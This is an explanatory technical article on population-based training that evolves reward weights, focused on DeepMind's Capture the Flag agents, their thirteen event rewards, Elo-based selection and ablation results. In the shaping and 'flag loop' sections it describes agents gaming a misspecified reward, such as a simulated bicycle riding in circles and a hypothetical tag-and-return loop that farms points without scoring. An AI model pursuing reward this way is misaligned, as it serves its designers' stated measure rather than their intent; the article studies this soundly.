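# Population-based training that evolves the reward weights of reinforcement-learning agents

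## Rewards, reward shaping and population-based training

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. The reward is a number the agent receives as it acts, and engineers normally decide in advance what earns it. Some systems leave part of that decision to a second program, which trains a population of agents side by side and varies how much each event is worth to each agent. It then copies the agents that do best on a separate measure, such as how often they win. The best-known example is the set of Capture the Flag agents that the AI laboratory DeepMind presented in 2018, which learned a team video game from thirteen event rewards that evolved in this way. The people who build such a system choose the separate measure but not the final reward, so it is unclear in what sense the search chooses the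 agent's objective and how people could inspect the result.

### Policy, reward and return

An agent's *policy* is the trained network that turns what the agent observes into actions. At each time step t the agent acts and receives a reward r_t, which may be zero or negative. Training changes the policy so that, on average, it earns a larger *discounted return*:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and changing it can change which policy is best. Suppose one policy earns a reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterwards, while another earns nothing for two steps and then 2. With γ = 0.9, the first return is 1 and the second is 0.9² × 2 = 1.62, so training favours the policy that waits. With γ = 0.5, the second return drops to 0.5, so training favours the policy that earns its reward immediately.

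### Sparse rewards and shaping

The obvious reward for a competitive game is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, given at the end. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) tried this reward in Capture the Flag, with 0 for a draw, and it led to "no learning".

The discount factor is part of the problem. A match lasted five minutes, or 4,500 steps at 15 steps a second, and γ was 0.99. About seven seconds before the end, a win is weighted by 0.37 in the return. A minute before the end, the weight is roughly 0.0001, and at the start of the match it is about 2 × 10⁻²⁰, which is negligible in practice.

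Moving γ closer to 1 would raise those figures, but one number at the end would still be the only signal for thousands of actions, some good and some bad. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *VICT* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents for long tasks, describes the usual crude solution of applying the same signal to every action in the attempt. A pointless step in a successful attempt then gets as much credit as the decisive one.

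The final reward may also never vary. *Tev* (2026), another paper on long agent tasks, reports 192 attempts, in 24 groups, that all ended with a reward of 0. The training method learned from differences in reward within each group, so it could learn nothing from these attempts. The remedy was to add partial credit for progress, with a weight of 0.25 that was not tuned and stayed the same in every run.

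Rewards that come only at the end sometimes work, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a language model learns from people's judgements of its answers. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes this success partly to the training algorithm, which converts the single late reward into a denser signal before using it. That conversion was evidently not enough in a long game against other learning agents.

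A *shaping reward* is an extra reward for intermediate steps. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as an auxiliary signal that supplements the task reward, and adds that it may help exploration and learning in long tasks if the designer chooses it well. Quake III Arena, the game behind the Capture the Flag experiments, already had a points scheme that could serve: six points for capturing the enemy flag, one for picking it up, and so on. Adding up such points gives the agent an *internal reward*, the signal on which its policy actually trains:

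internal reward at step t = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + w₃e₃ + …

Each e is 1 if its event happens at that step and 0 otherwise. Each w is a *reward weight*, the amount that one occurrence of its event adds to the reward.

A person or an algorithm has to choose the reward weights, and bad weights can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. For example, a task might give a reward of 1 on completion, and its designer might add 0.1 for every step the agent spends near the goal. With γ = 0.99, an agent that stays near the goal forever collects 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 10, ten times the reward for finishing. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) also warns that bonuses repeated at every step can favour delaying the end, and notes that even a one-time bonus for a milestone can change which course of action appears best. A 1999 theorem shows that a special form of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but ordinary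 event bonuses do not have that form. In practice, designers often choose the weights by trial and error, and each trial can require a full training run.

### Population-based training

Reward weights can be treated as *hyperparameters*, the settings that govern how an agent learns and that ordinary training doesn't change. The most familiar is the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the network. Engineers conventionally choose hyperparameters in one of two ways. They can train many networks at once with different settings and keep the best, which is quick but uses much of the computing power on poor settings. Or they can train one network, adjust the settings based on the result and start again, which tends to find better settings but takes many runs in a row.

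Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, combined the two. In *population-based training*, or PBT, many networks train at once, and settings and partly trained networks pass between them along the way. Each member of the population has network parameters θ and hyperparameters h, and runs through a loop of five operations:

1. *Step* makes one ordinary training update to θ under the current h.
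2. *Eval* scores the current network. In the reinforcement-learning experiments the score came from the rewards of the last ten episodes.
3. *Ready* checks whether the member has trained for long enough since its last change of settings. In those experiments the wait was between one and ten million agent steps.
4. *Exploit* compares the member with the others. In one version, a member in the bottom 20% of the ranking discards its own θ and h and copies those of a random member of the top 20%.
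5. *Explore* alters the copied h, either by multiplying each setting by 1.2 or 0.8 at random or by drawing a new value from the original range.

The member then returns to the first operation with a strong network and slightly different settings. A member that copies nobody continues with its own settings. The first operation is the *inner loop*, in which reinforcement learning improves a policy. The other four make up the slower *outer loop*, which adjusts the settings. No central process needs to run the population, because members can write their scores and saved networks to shared storage and read each other's. With enough machines, the whole procedure takes about as long as a single training run.

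Gradient descent, the usual form of *step*, changes θ in the direction that improves the training objective, so that objective must be differentiable. *Exploit* only compares the scores of two networks, so the selection score need not be differentiable. It also need not be the function on which the networks train, although Jaderberg and colleagues add that the two ought to be correlated. A win rate, which provides no gradient, can therefore be used to select among agents that train on event rewards.

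Their machine-translation experiment applies the separation outside games. BLEU, a standard score that compares a machine translation with human ones, is usually impossible to train on directly. The team trained 32 translation networks in the ordinary way and used BLEU only to select among them. The test score rose from the baseline's 22.30 to 22.65, a small gain, but engineers had already tuned that baseline heavily by hand.

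*Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (Borghi, Im and Pareschi, 2026) gives a similar mathematical account of PBT, in which each network quickly lowers its own loss and the population slowly raises its fitness by copying. The *fitness measure* is the score the outer loop uses to decide which networks to copy.

One of the 2017 experiments already used PBT to tune a reward weight. The experiment trained Feudal Networks, agents in which one part of the network sets goals for another and rewards it for pursuing them, on four Atari games. PBT tuned the weight on that extra reward, along with the learning rate and a setting that encourages varied actions. Average performance rose from 147% to 181% of the human level. Since all three settings changed together, the reward weight's share of the gain can't be determined from this figure.

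### A worked example

Jaderberg and colleagues also built a toy problem small enough to follow by hand. The network has only two parameters, θ₀ and θ₁, and the true score is

Q = 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²),

which is highest, at 1.2, when both parameters are 0. Training cannot use Q. It can only climb a surrogate,

Q̂ = 1.2 − (h₀θ₀² + h₁θ₁²),

whose shape depends on two hyperparameters. The outer loop can read off the value of Q but does not know its formula. There are two workers. Both start at θ = [0.9, 0.9], where Q is −0.42, and one has h = [1, 0] while the other has h = [0, 1].

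If the settings stay fixed, both workers reach a point where more training does not improve the true score. With h = [1, 0], the surrogate is 1.2 − θ₀², so training shrinks θ₀ to nearly 0 and leaves θ₁ at 0.9. The surrogate reaches its maximum of 1.2, but the true score reaches only 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. The other worker shrinks θ₁ instead, leaves θ₀ unchanged, and ends with the same score.

PBT overcomes this by having the weaker worker copy the better one every four steps and then alter its direction slightly. At first, each worker can make progress on only one parameter. If one copies the other's θ and keeps working on the parameter the other neglected, it combines their progress. In the original experiment, most of the improvement came from copying, and the altered settings added a little.

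*Visualizing Population Based Training (PBT) Hyperparameter Optimization*, a tutorial for the open-source computing library Ray, includes a full log of a similar run. That run differs in that the true score multiplies θ₀² by 3/4, the outer loop also tunes the learning rate, and each altered setting has a 50% chance of being a new random value. Worker A began with h = [0, 1] and worker B with h = [1, 0].

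| Steps | Score of A | Score of B | Exchange | Copier's new h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.244 | 0.064 | B copies A | [0, 0.27] |
| 8 | 0.442 | 0.268 | B copies A | [0.92, 0.63] |
| 12 | 0.528 | 0.683 | A copies B | [1.10, 0.03] |
| 16 | 0.824 | 0.847 | A copies B | [1.10, 0.76] |
| 20 | 0.955 | 0.959 | A copies B | [1.10, 0.75] |

At step 4, B inherited an h₀ of 0, and multiplying it by 1.2 left it at 0, so B still could not make progress on θ₀. Four steps later, a new draw made both settings positive, and B immediately overtook A. By step 12, B's score had passed 0.59, the most that A's original settings could have reached. After 100 steps, both workers scored about 1.2, whereas the same two starting settings finished at 0.59 and 0.39 without PBT. Similarly, a search that only multiplies reward weights can never change a weight of exactly 0 or turn a bonus into a penalty.

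The search never found h = [1, 1], which corresponds to the true objective. A finished with roughly [0.89, 0.45] and B with roughly [1.11, 0.26]. The search did not need to find the true objective, because the surrogate peaks at θ = [0, 0] whenever both values of h are positive. This property makes the toy problem easier, and a game reward may not have it.

Borghi and colleagues use a version whose surrogate contains a bias, b, which moves the peak to θ = [b, b]. With b = 0.1, perfect training would end at a true score of 1.18 instead of 1.2. They ran 100 agents and let them copy one another every 50 training steps. The median true score jumped towards the maximum after each round of copying, then fell until the next one. It fell because the altered settings had given the agents slightly wrong targets, and training moved the agents to those targets, improving their surrogate scores.

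### Schedules of settings

An ordinary search returns one set of hyperparameters for the whole of training. PBT can change them at every exchange, so it finds a schedule. Searching over schedules directly would be infeasible, because the number of possible schedules grows exponentially with the length of training. PBT builds one during training, greedily copying whatever scores best at the moment.

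PBT found some schedules that few engineers would have tried. In the translation experiment, a dropout rate (the share of a network's units that training switches off at random) rose almost tenfold, returned to its starting value and then slowly climbed again. On a set of 3D navigation and memory tasks, Jaderberg and colleagues compared full PBT with training that used PBT's final settings throughout. Full PBT did better, which suggests that the changes during training mattered as well as the final values.

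They also tested copying networks and adapting hyperparameters separately, with 20 agents on four of those tasks. On one task, full PBT scored 87.5 and random search without PBT scored 77.4. Copying only the networks scored 56.3 and adapting only the hyperparameters scored 44.2, both worse than random search. On another task, copying only the networks scored 56.0, slightly ahead of full PBT's 53.2. Full PBT was best on three of the four tasks, which is good evidence for combining the two, but the sample is small.

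An agent's final reward weights are only the last of those used in its training, and earlier weights that the search has since dropped may still influence its policy. The agent's *lineage* is the full chain of copies and changes that produced its network and reward weights. In each of the 2017 experiments for which the team drew a family tree, all the final agents descended from a single initial agent.

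### Elo ratings

When agents play against each other, a raw win rate is a poor fitness measure, since it depends on who the opponents were. The *Elo rating*, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess, corrects for this. Each player has a number, and the difference between two numbers gives the chance that one beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

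An agent has a 50% chance of beating an opponent with the same rating, a 64% chance if its rating is 100 points higher, and a 76% chance if it is 200 points higher. The ratings are chosen to make the observed wins and losses most likely.

Capture the Flag is a team game, so Jaderberg and colleagues assumed that a team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings. To compare two agents, they estimated the result of a match between two copies of one and two copies of the other. This doubles the rating gap. An agent rated 100 points above another has a 64% chance of winning one against one, but a 76% chance when each plays with a copy of itself. Because the formula uses only rating differences, the gaps don't change if every agent in a population improves by the same amount. Researchers need a fixed opponent, such as a scripted bot, to detect that improvement.

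## The Capture the Flag agents and their evolved rewards

The Capture the Flag agents learned nothing when they were rewarded only for winning, but a match also contains many smaller events that can be rewarded. DeepMind's researchers listed thirteen of these events, marked each as good or bad, and used population-based training to set the weight of each one in the reward.

### The game and the training set-up

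Each team has a base with a flag. To score a capture, a player picks up the other team's flag by touching it, carries it home and touches their own flag. The player's own flag must be at its base at that moment, so defence matters as well as attack. Players can also tag opponents with a laser-like gadget. A tagged player drops any flag they are carrying and reappears at their own base after a delay. A dropped flag returns to its base if a player from its own team touches it, but an opponent who reaches it first can carry it on. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

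At every step, each agent received an 84 × 84 pixel image from its own point of view and chose one of 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging. The maps were indoor mazes or hilly outdoor landscapes that varied from match to match, so memorising one layout did not help. The agents did not learn from examples of human play, and teammates could communicate only through their actions in the game.

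Jaderberg and colleagues trained 30 agents at once in two-against-two matches. Each agent played about 450,000 matches, or two billion steps. At five minutes a match, that is a little over four years of continuous play, consistent with the roughly four years reported in a news article by Wan (2019).

For every match, the system picked one agent at random and then three others, favouring those with a similar Elo rating. An agent that the first would beat half the time was the most likely to be chosen. One that it would beat two-thirds of the time was about 60% as likely, and one that it would beat five times in six was about 14% as likely. The system then split the four agents into two random teams. Close matches are useful for training because the result is uncertain, and mixing partners and opponents discouraged agents from relying on one teammate's habits.

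### The two objectives

The inner loop and the outer loop each have an objective. In slightly simplified notation, they are

J_inner(π_p | w_p) = E [ w_p(ρ_p,0) + γ w_p(ρ_p,1) + γ² w_p(ρ_p,2) + … + γᵀ w_p(ρ_p,T) ]

J_outer(w_p, φ_p | **π**) = E [ P(π_p's team wins | ω, π_ι) ]

The bar inside each pair of brackets means "given". The loop adjusts what stands to the left of the bar and treats what stands to the right as fixed. The symbols are as follows:

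- p is the number of one agent in the population, π_p is that agent's policy, and **π** is the set of all thirty policies.
- ρ_p,t is the game-point signal that agent p receives at step t. It has a different value for each of the thirteen events.
- w_p is the agent's table of reward weights. It converts the signal into the internal reward w_p(ρ_p,t), which is 0 when nothing has happened.
- γ is the discount factor, 0.99, and T is the last step of the match.
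- φ_p stands for the agent's other settings, such as its learning rate.
- ι is the list of players in the match, which the matchmaking rule draws from the population, and π_ι is the set of their policies.
- ω is the map and the random numbers that the game uses.
- P is the probability of winning, with ties broken at random.
- E is the average over many matches, with different players and maps. In J_inner it also covers the different actions the players might take.

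J_inner is the discounted return from the previous section, with the weighted events as the reward, and J_outer is the chance of winning.

A third formula in the paper connects the two:

π_p = optimise(J_inner, w_p, φ_p)

Reinforcement learning produces the policy from the agent's reward weights and settings. The weights appear nowhere else in J_outer, so they can affect the chance of winning only by changing how the agent learns to play. A more generous reward therefore doesn't by itself give an agent an advantage in selection. If a mutation doubled all thirteen weights, the agent would immediately earn twice as much internal reward, but it would win no more matches unless the larger weights happened to help it learn.

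The actual training only approximates these formulas. Taken literally, they require a full training run for each set of weights before evaluating it, but in practice the outer loop compares agents that are still learning. It also cannot compute J_outer exactly, so it estimates the chance of winning from Elo ratings based on the training matches.

The researchers also trained the network on side tasks that J_inner does not include, such as predicting the next reward, to help it learn useful features. PBT tuned the weights of these tasks along with the reward weights.

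### The thirteen events

The researchers gave each event a positive or negative sign, depending on whether it should add to or subtract from the internal reward. The last column lists the points that Quake III Arena awards by default, which they used as a fixed reward in their comparison runs.

| Event | Sign | Quake points |
|---|---|---|
| I am tagged while carrying the flag | − | 0 |
| I am tagged without the flag | − | 0 |
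| I capture the flag | + | 6 |
| I pick up the flag | + | 1 |
| I return the flag | + | 1 |
| My teammate captures the flag | + | 5 |
| My teammate picks up the flag | + | 0 |
| My teammate returns the flag | + | 0 |
| I tag an opponent who has the flag | + | 2 |
| I tag an opponent without the flag | + | 1 |
| The opponents capture the flag | − | 0 |
| The opponents pick up the flag | − | 0 |
| The opponents return the flag | − | 0 |

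Quake awards points for only six of the thirteen events. It gives none for a teammate's pick-up or return. It also has no penalties, so an agent that trains on Quake points loses no points when an opponent tags it or the other team scores.

Unlike the final result, these events happen soon enough to affect what an agent learns. Suppose an agent needs ten seconds to reach the enemy flag and another ten to carry it home. Ten seconds is 150 steps, so a reward ten seconds away is discounted by a factor of 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 0.22. Under Quake points, the pick-up adds 1 × 0.22 = 0.22 to the agent's return at the moment it sets out, and the capture adds 6 × 0.22² = 0.29. The two events therefore have a similar influence on the decision to set out, although the capture is worth six times as many points. Reward weights can be misleading about an agent's priorities if one ignores how far apart the events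 are in time.

Each agent's network received the screen image and the internal reward from the previous step, but not the list of events itself. Changing a reward weight therefore changed one of the network's inputs as well as the behaviour that training reinforced.

In *Capture the Flag*, DeepMind's summary of the version published in *Science*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) write that the agents learn "all from a single reinforcement signal per match", namely whether their team won. This fairly describes the outer loop, but in the inner loop the agents learned from thirteen kinds of event, and people had already decided which of them were good.

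### Starting weights

Each weight starts at

w = sign × ε,

where ε is a random number between 0.1 and 10. The draw is *log-uniform*, which means that the logarithm of ε is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range. A value between 0.1 and 1 is therefore as likely as one between 1 and 10.

The paper adds that the draw is independent for each agent, but it does not specify whether an agent makes one draw for all thirteen weights or a separate draw for each. The formula has a single ε with no event label. Taken literally, it gives all of an agent's weights the same initial size, so a capture counts as much as a tag. The thirty agents would then start out differing only in the overall scale of their rewards, and any difference in priority between events would have to come from later mutations.

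If each event's weight is drawn separately, the population starts with much more variety. Any two of an agent's weights have a one in four chance of differing by more than a factor of ten. Some agents would start out rewarded mostly for tagging and others mostly for captures, and selection could act on that difference from the start. The size of later mutations then matters much less.

### How the weights change

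An agent's reward weights change only when it copies a stronger agent. Jaderberg and colleagues report that the copied weights then have a 5% probability of changing by ±20%. The agent must play 1,000 matches before it can alter anything again, which gives reinforcement learning time to respond to the new reward.

Since these changes only multiply a weight by 1.2 or 0.8, the reward for each event kept the sign that the researchers had given it. The search could adjust the size of the penalty for getting tagged, for example, but could never turn it into a bonus. A small bonus could conceivably help, since a tagged player reappears at home, where the team may need a defender.

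The search also could not remove an event from the reward. Reducing a weight to a hundredth of its size would take 21 downward changes, and the weight would still not be zero.

If the 5% applies to each weight separately, which is the most natural reading, then the chance that an alteration leaves all thirteen unchanged is

0.95¹³ = 0.51.

About half of alterations therefore produce an agent with the same internal reward as the agent it copied. Another 35% change one weight, and 14% change two or more. If the 5% instead applies once to the whole set of values, 95% of alterations leave the reward unchanged.

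Doubling a weight takes about four 20% increases, because 1.2⁴ is 2.07. Halving it takes about three 20% decreases, because 0.8³ is 0.51. To go from equal weights to the six-to-one ratio that Quake uses for a capture and a pick-up, the search would need about ten increases to the capture weight, or nine changes split between raising the capture weight and lowering the pick-up weight.

An agent must wait 1,000 matches after each alteration, so it can make at most about 450 alterations in the 450,000 matches of training. Each alteration has a 5% chance of changing a particular weight, so 450 alterations would change that weight about 22 times on average. The real number was probably lower, because an agent alters its values only after losing a comparison, which may not happen as soon as the wait is over.

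The upward and downward changes also don't quite cancel out. A weight that rises once and falls once ends at 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of its original value, and after eleven changes in each direction it would be at 0.64. Even without selection, the typical weight would slowly shrink. This affects all thirteen weights equally on average, so it doesn't favour any event, but it could account for a moderate fall in a weight's absolute size.

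### When one agent copies another

The outer loop regularly compared each agent with another from the population, using the Elo estimate for two copies of each. According to the paper, if an agent's estimated chance of winning was "less than 70%", the losing agent copied the better one.

This can't be quite what the researchers meant. The two agents' chances add up to 100%, so at least one is always below 70%. Taken literally, the rule would lead to copying after every comparison, even between agents of almost equal strength.

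One plausible correction is that the weaker agent copies the stronger one when the stronger one would win at least 70% of the time. Under the team version of the Elo formula, that requires a gap of about 74 points. IEEE Spectrum's article on the *Science* version describes a different rule, in which an agent copies another if its winning chances are less than 70% "as high as another's". The weaker agent would then copy whenever its chance of winning fell below 41%, which is a gap of only 31 points.

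*Sample Factory* (2020) describes a later system for training agents in 3D games and gives a clearer rule for copying. An agent copies the best agent in the population if its own win rate is less than half of the best agent's. The 70% figure appears there too, but it refers to the bottom 70% of the population, whose settings and reward weights the system alters every five million frames.

The choice between a threshold of 31 and 74 points affects how the reward weights evolve. With a low threshold, agents copy one another after small and possibly accidental differences in rating, and an unusual set of weights has less time to raise its agent's rating before a copy of a slightly stronger agent replaces it. A high threshold preserves more variety but slows the spread of useful weights. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) describes a similar trade-off for the time between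 rounds of copying, where very short intervals reduce diversity and can trap the search in a local optimum. Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of keeping a population diverse and the greediness of PBT among the limitations of their method.

### How the weights moved

The paper plots the weights of three of the thirteen events during training. The agent's reward for picking up the opponents' flag was large early on and later fell, while its reward for tagging an opponent and its penalty for a capture by the opponents both doubled.

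This is a plausible order for learning the game. A new agent that wanders the map will sometimes touch the enemy flag by accident, long before it can carry one home, so a large reward for the pick-up gives it something to learn from. Once every agent can fetch a flag, matches depend more on stopping the other team. Jaderberg and colleagues similarly connect the growing penalty for opponents' captures with agents defending their home base more often late in training.

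This explanation warrants some caution, because random mutation alone can double a weight. If a weight changes 22 times, and each change is equally likely to go up or down, it has a 14% chance of at least doubling, which requires at least 14 upward changes. With only 11 changes, it needs at least 8 upward ones, and the chance is 11%. Among thirteen weights that had no effect on winning, one or two would be expected to double by luck.

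That calculation is only a rough guide to the published curves, which show the size of each weight relative to the others. A curve can rise because its own weight increased or because the others decreased. The paper doesn't specify which of the two tagging events it plotted.

Copying makes it harder still to say why a particular weight became common. An agent that copies another receives its network, thirteen reward weights and eight other settings together. If the network is strong because of a good learning rate, its reward weights will spread through the population too. A run with the same mutations but random copying would show how far the weights drift without selection, but the paper's comparison runs don't include one.

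The plotted changes are therefore consistent with selection for winning, but they are weak evidence that selection caused them. Runs without evolved rewards provide better evidence that those rewards were useful.

### What the comparison runs found

In a tournament, the researchers randomly matched 40 human players with agents as teammates and opponents. Pairs of agents captured on average 16 more flags per match than pairs of humans. Wan gives the agents' Elo rating as 1600, compared with 1300 for strong human players and 1050 for average ones.

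The agents' quick reactions explain some of this advantage, but apparently not all of it. Jaderberg and colleagues also trained agents that saw the game 267 milliseconds late, and strong human players won only 21% of their matches against them. Two professional game testers did better by studying a pair of the original agents. After six hours of practice on a single map, they could win consistently because they had learned the agents' preferred routes and how to avoid them. When the map changed with every match, they won 25% of the time. The outer loop selected agents for their strength against the rest of the population, which evidently did not protect them from opponents who played in ways the population never had.

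The researchers trained several simpler versions of the system to find out which parts mattered. The simplest trained only on wins and losses, and its rating stayed close to that of an agent acting at random. A version trained on Quake points did learn, but its rating levelled off below that of strong human players.

Both of these versions played only against copies of themselves, without a population or PBT, so the experiment doesn't show whether a population could have learned from wins and losses alone. Nobody reported trying this, but it seems unlikely to work, because all thirty agents would face the same discounting problem and the outer loop would have only small differences in skill to select on.

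The most detailed comparison uses a test called *fetch*, which is Capture the Flag with no opponents. In each of ten thousand matches, two copies of an agent had five minutes to bring home as many flags as they could on a map they had never seen.

| Agent | Reward in training | Flags per match |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted Quake bot | None | 14 |
| Self-play | Fixed Quake points | 9 |
| PBT | Fixed Quake points | 14 |
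| PBT | Evolved weights | 23 |
| PBT with two-speed network (the full agent) | Evolved weights | 37 |
| Simpler network, trained only on fetch | +1 for a pick-up or capture | 30 |
| Two-speed network, trained only on fetch | +1 for a pick-up or capture | 44 |

The two-speed network has one part that updates at every step and another that updates once every several steps, which helps the agent remember and plan over longer periods. It raised the score from 23 to 37, the largest difference in the table. Replacing fixed Quake points with evolved weights raised the score from 14 to 23, a gain of 64%.

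The last two rows show that agents trained only on fetch, with a simple reward written in advance, did better on that task than agents that had learned the full game. A reward therefore doesn't have to be evolved to work well, at least for a task without opponents.

The increase from 14 to 23 is the best published measure of what the evolved rewards contributed. The two versions used the same kind of network, the same matchmaking and the same PBT procedure for the other settings. Only the reward was meant to differ, but it differed in more than one respect.

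The most important difference is the number of events that are rewarded or penalized. Quake points give a weight of zero to seven of the thirteen events, while an agent with evolved weights starts with a non-zero weight for all of them. From its first match, before any evolution, it loses reward when the opponents score and gains some when its teammate picks up a flag. It therefore gets more frequent feedback, including kinds that an agent trained on Quake points never receives. This longer list of events could account for some, and conceivably all, of the nine extra flags.

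The evolved weights also differed between agents and changed over time. Agents with different rewards may learn different styles of play, which would make them more varied training partners for one another. Changing the weights during training could also help, as changing other settings did in the earlier PBT experiments. Evolving the reward could therefore be useful even if the search did not find especially good final weights.

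Fetch is a somewhat indirect test, because it measures how well two agents navigate and share the work, while the outer loop selected for winning. No agent tags another in fetch and no opponent captures a flag, so two of the three weights in the published plot are for events that never occur there. The full combination of components also did best in the paper's tournaments, which measured winning directly. The rating curve in DeepMind's 2019 summary shows less about the reward, because it compares the full agent only with the two self-play versions, which differ from it in training partners and network as well as reward.

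A few more runs could distinguish between these explanations. Agents could train under PBT with all thirteen events and fixed weights, for example +1 for every good event and −1 for every bad one. If they also fetched about 23 flags, the longer list of events would account for the gain. Another run could evolve only the six weights that Quake already uses, which would test evolution without the extra events. A third could train a new population from scratch with the final evolved weights fixed. If it did as well as the original agents, the search would have found a good reward, but a much lower score would suggest that most of the gain came from changing the weights during training.

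## The fitness measure, the internal reward and what the trained agent pursues

Researchers use the word *objective* for three different things in a system like DeepMind's: the fitness measure, the internal reward, and whatever the trained policy tends to bring about. The claim that nobody chose an agent's objective means something different in each sense of the word.

### One agent, three objectives

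In Capture the Flag, the chance of winning determined which networks survived, and the weighted game events determined how each network changed between rounds of copying. Training only made some of the policy's actions more likely than others, and did not put either objective into the policy as an instruction.

A policy *pursues* an outcome if it reliably reaches that outcome from different starting points and gets around obstacles on the way. The word describes behaviour and does not imply desire.

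Suppose an agent trained on Quake points leads by one capture with 25 seconds left. Guarding its own flag probably gives it the best chance of winning, so the fitness measure favours staying at home. But the agent gets more internal reward by leaving, because the 20-second trip to the enemy flag and back adds about 0.51 to the discounted return, while a capture by the other team carries no penalty.

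The policy might pursue something other than the fitness measure or the internal reward. On the indoor maps, the red team's flag always stood in a red room and the blue team's in a blue one, and the other rooms were grey. A policy that heads for the enemy's flag would therefore have behaved almost identically in training to one that heads for the room in the enemy's colour. On a map with the flag in a grey room, the second policy would go to the wrong place instead of fetching the flag. Nobody could have told the two policies apart beforehand from the win rate or the reward weights.

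The real agents also did things that are not listed in the event table. Jaderberg and colleagues found that the full agents waited in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear, although no event rewards waiting. Agents also began to follow a teammate carrying the flag, then stopped doing so midway through training. Both behaviours make sense as ways of getting later rewards, but a reader could only have guessed at them from the thirteen weights.

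### When a weight is only a training aid

A reward weight is merely a training aid if it affects how quickly an agent learns but not which policy maximizes the agent's training return. If changing the weight changes that policy, the weight is part of the objective.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of shaping reward that is always a mere training aid. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

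F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Their theorem states that every policy that is best with this addition is also best without it, and vice versa. The reason is visible when one adds up the extra rewards along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The total depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. (If the task ends, the potential has to be zero at the end, or a leftover term remains.)

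Bonuses that are not potential-based can go wrong quickly. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a bicycle that moves along a row of states to a goal with a reward of 100. Each step has a reward of −1. If the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal and nothing for a step away, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1. The bicycle therefore gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and without discounting it can repeat this forever. The potential-based version also subtracts 3 for each step back, so going back and forth no longer yields a gain. Klassen also quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards its goal and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius.

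Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any shaping reward without the potential-based form changes the best policy in at least one environment. Such a reward may still be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer needs to know something about that environment to be sure.

Capture the Flag has several learning agents, so the best policy for one depends on what the others do. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* notes that potential-based shaping has a similar guarantee for such games. In theory, it does not change their Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no player can do better by changing only its own policy. Shaping can still affect how the agents explore, and so presumably which equilibrium they reach.

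The guarantee doesn't cover learning speed. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a humanoid robot, found that learning was only marginally faster with potential-based shaping than with ordinary shaping. But the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to changes in scale, as one would expect, because their weights cannot change the best policy.

### The flag loop

The theorem provides a simple test for event rewards. If two paths start in the same state, end in the same state and take the same time, potential-based shaping must add the same amount to both. One such path in Capture the Flag is to wait at home, which earns nothing if no event happens. Another is this loop:

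1. The agent walks to the enemy base and picks up the flag.
2. An opponent tags the agent, which drops the flag.
3. An opponent touches the flag, which returns to its base.
4. The agent reappears at its own base and can start again.

Let w_pick be the reward for picking up the flag, and let p be the combined size of the penalties for being tagged while carrying it and for the opponents returning it. If these events happen almost at once, each loop earns w_pick − p, which is positive whenever w_pick is larger than p. Under Quake points, each loop earns 1 − 0 = 1, so Quake points fail the test. The defender also gains 2 points for tagging the carrier and 1 for returning the flag. Two teams could therefore both keep collecting points indefinitely without either scoring a capture.

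A loop that pays is not necessarily the best policy, because the agent could be capturing flags instead. To compare the two, suppose that the walk to the enemy flag takes 150 steps and the walk home another 150. Getting tagged is a shortcut home, so suppose that the tag and the delay before reappearing take only 50 steps. With γ = 0.99 and w_cap as the reward for a capture, repeating each plan has a return of about

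capturing: (0.99¹⁵⁰ w_pick + 0.99³⁰⁰ w_cap) ÷ (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) = 0.233 w_pick + 0.052 w_cap

looping: 0.99¹⁵⁰ (w_pick − p) ÷ (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) = 0.256 (w_pick − p)

The loop is better when w_pick is greater than about 2.3 w_cap + 11p. The table gives some examples.

| w_pick | w_cap | p | γ | Return from capturing | Return from looping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.28 | −0.26 |
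| 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.99 | 2.38 | 2.51 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 2.38 | 2.30 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.999 | 36.0 | 42.7 |

With the Quake points in the first row, the loop yields a positive total reward, but capturing yields about twice as much. With the equal weights in the second row, the loop's total reward is negative. In the third row, the pick-up is worth ten times as much as the capture and the penalties are small, so the loop becomes the better plan. All of those weights lie within the starting range, so an agent could have begun with such a reward if each event's weight was drawn separately at random.

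These figures assume that an agent trying to capture a flag always gets it home. Against good defenders it often won't, which lowers the return from capturing and makes the loop more competitive. Jaderberg and colleagues report no agent that looped, and one that did would win few matches and probably lose its place in the population. The example still shows that the event weights are part of the inner objective, since within the range the search could reach, they determine whether scoring or getting tagged yields more reward.

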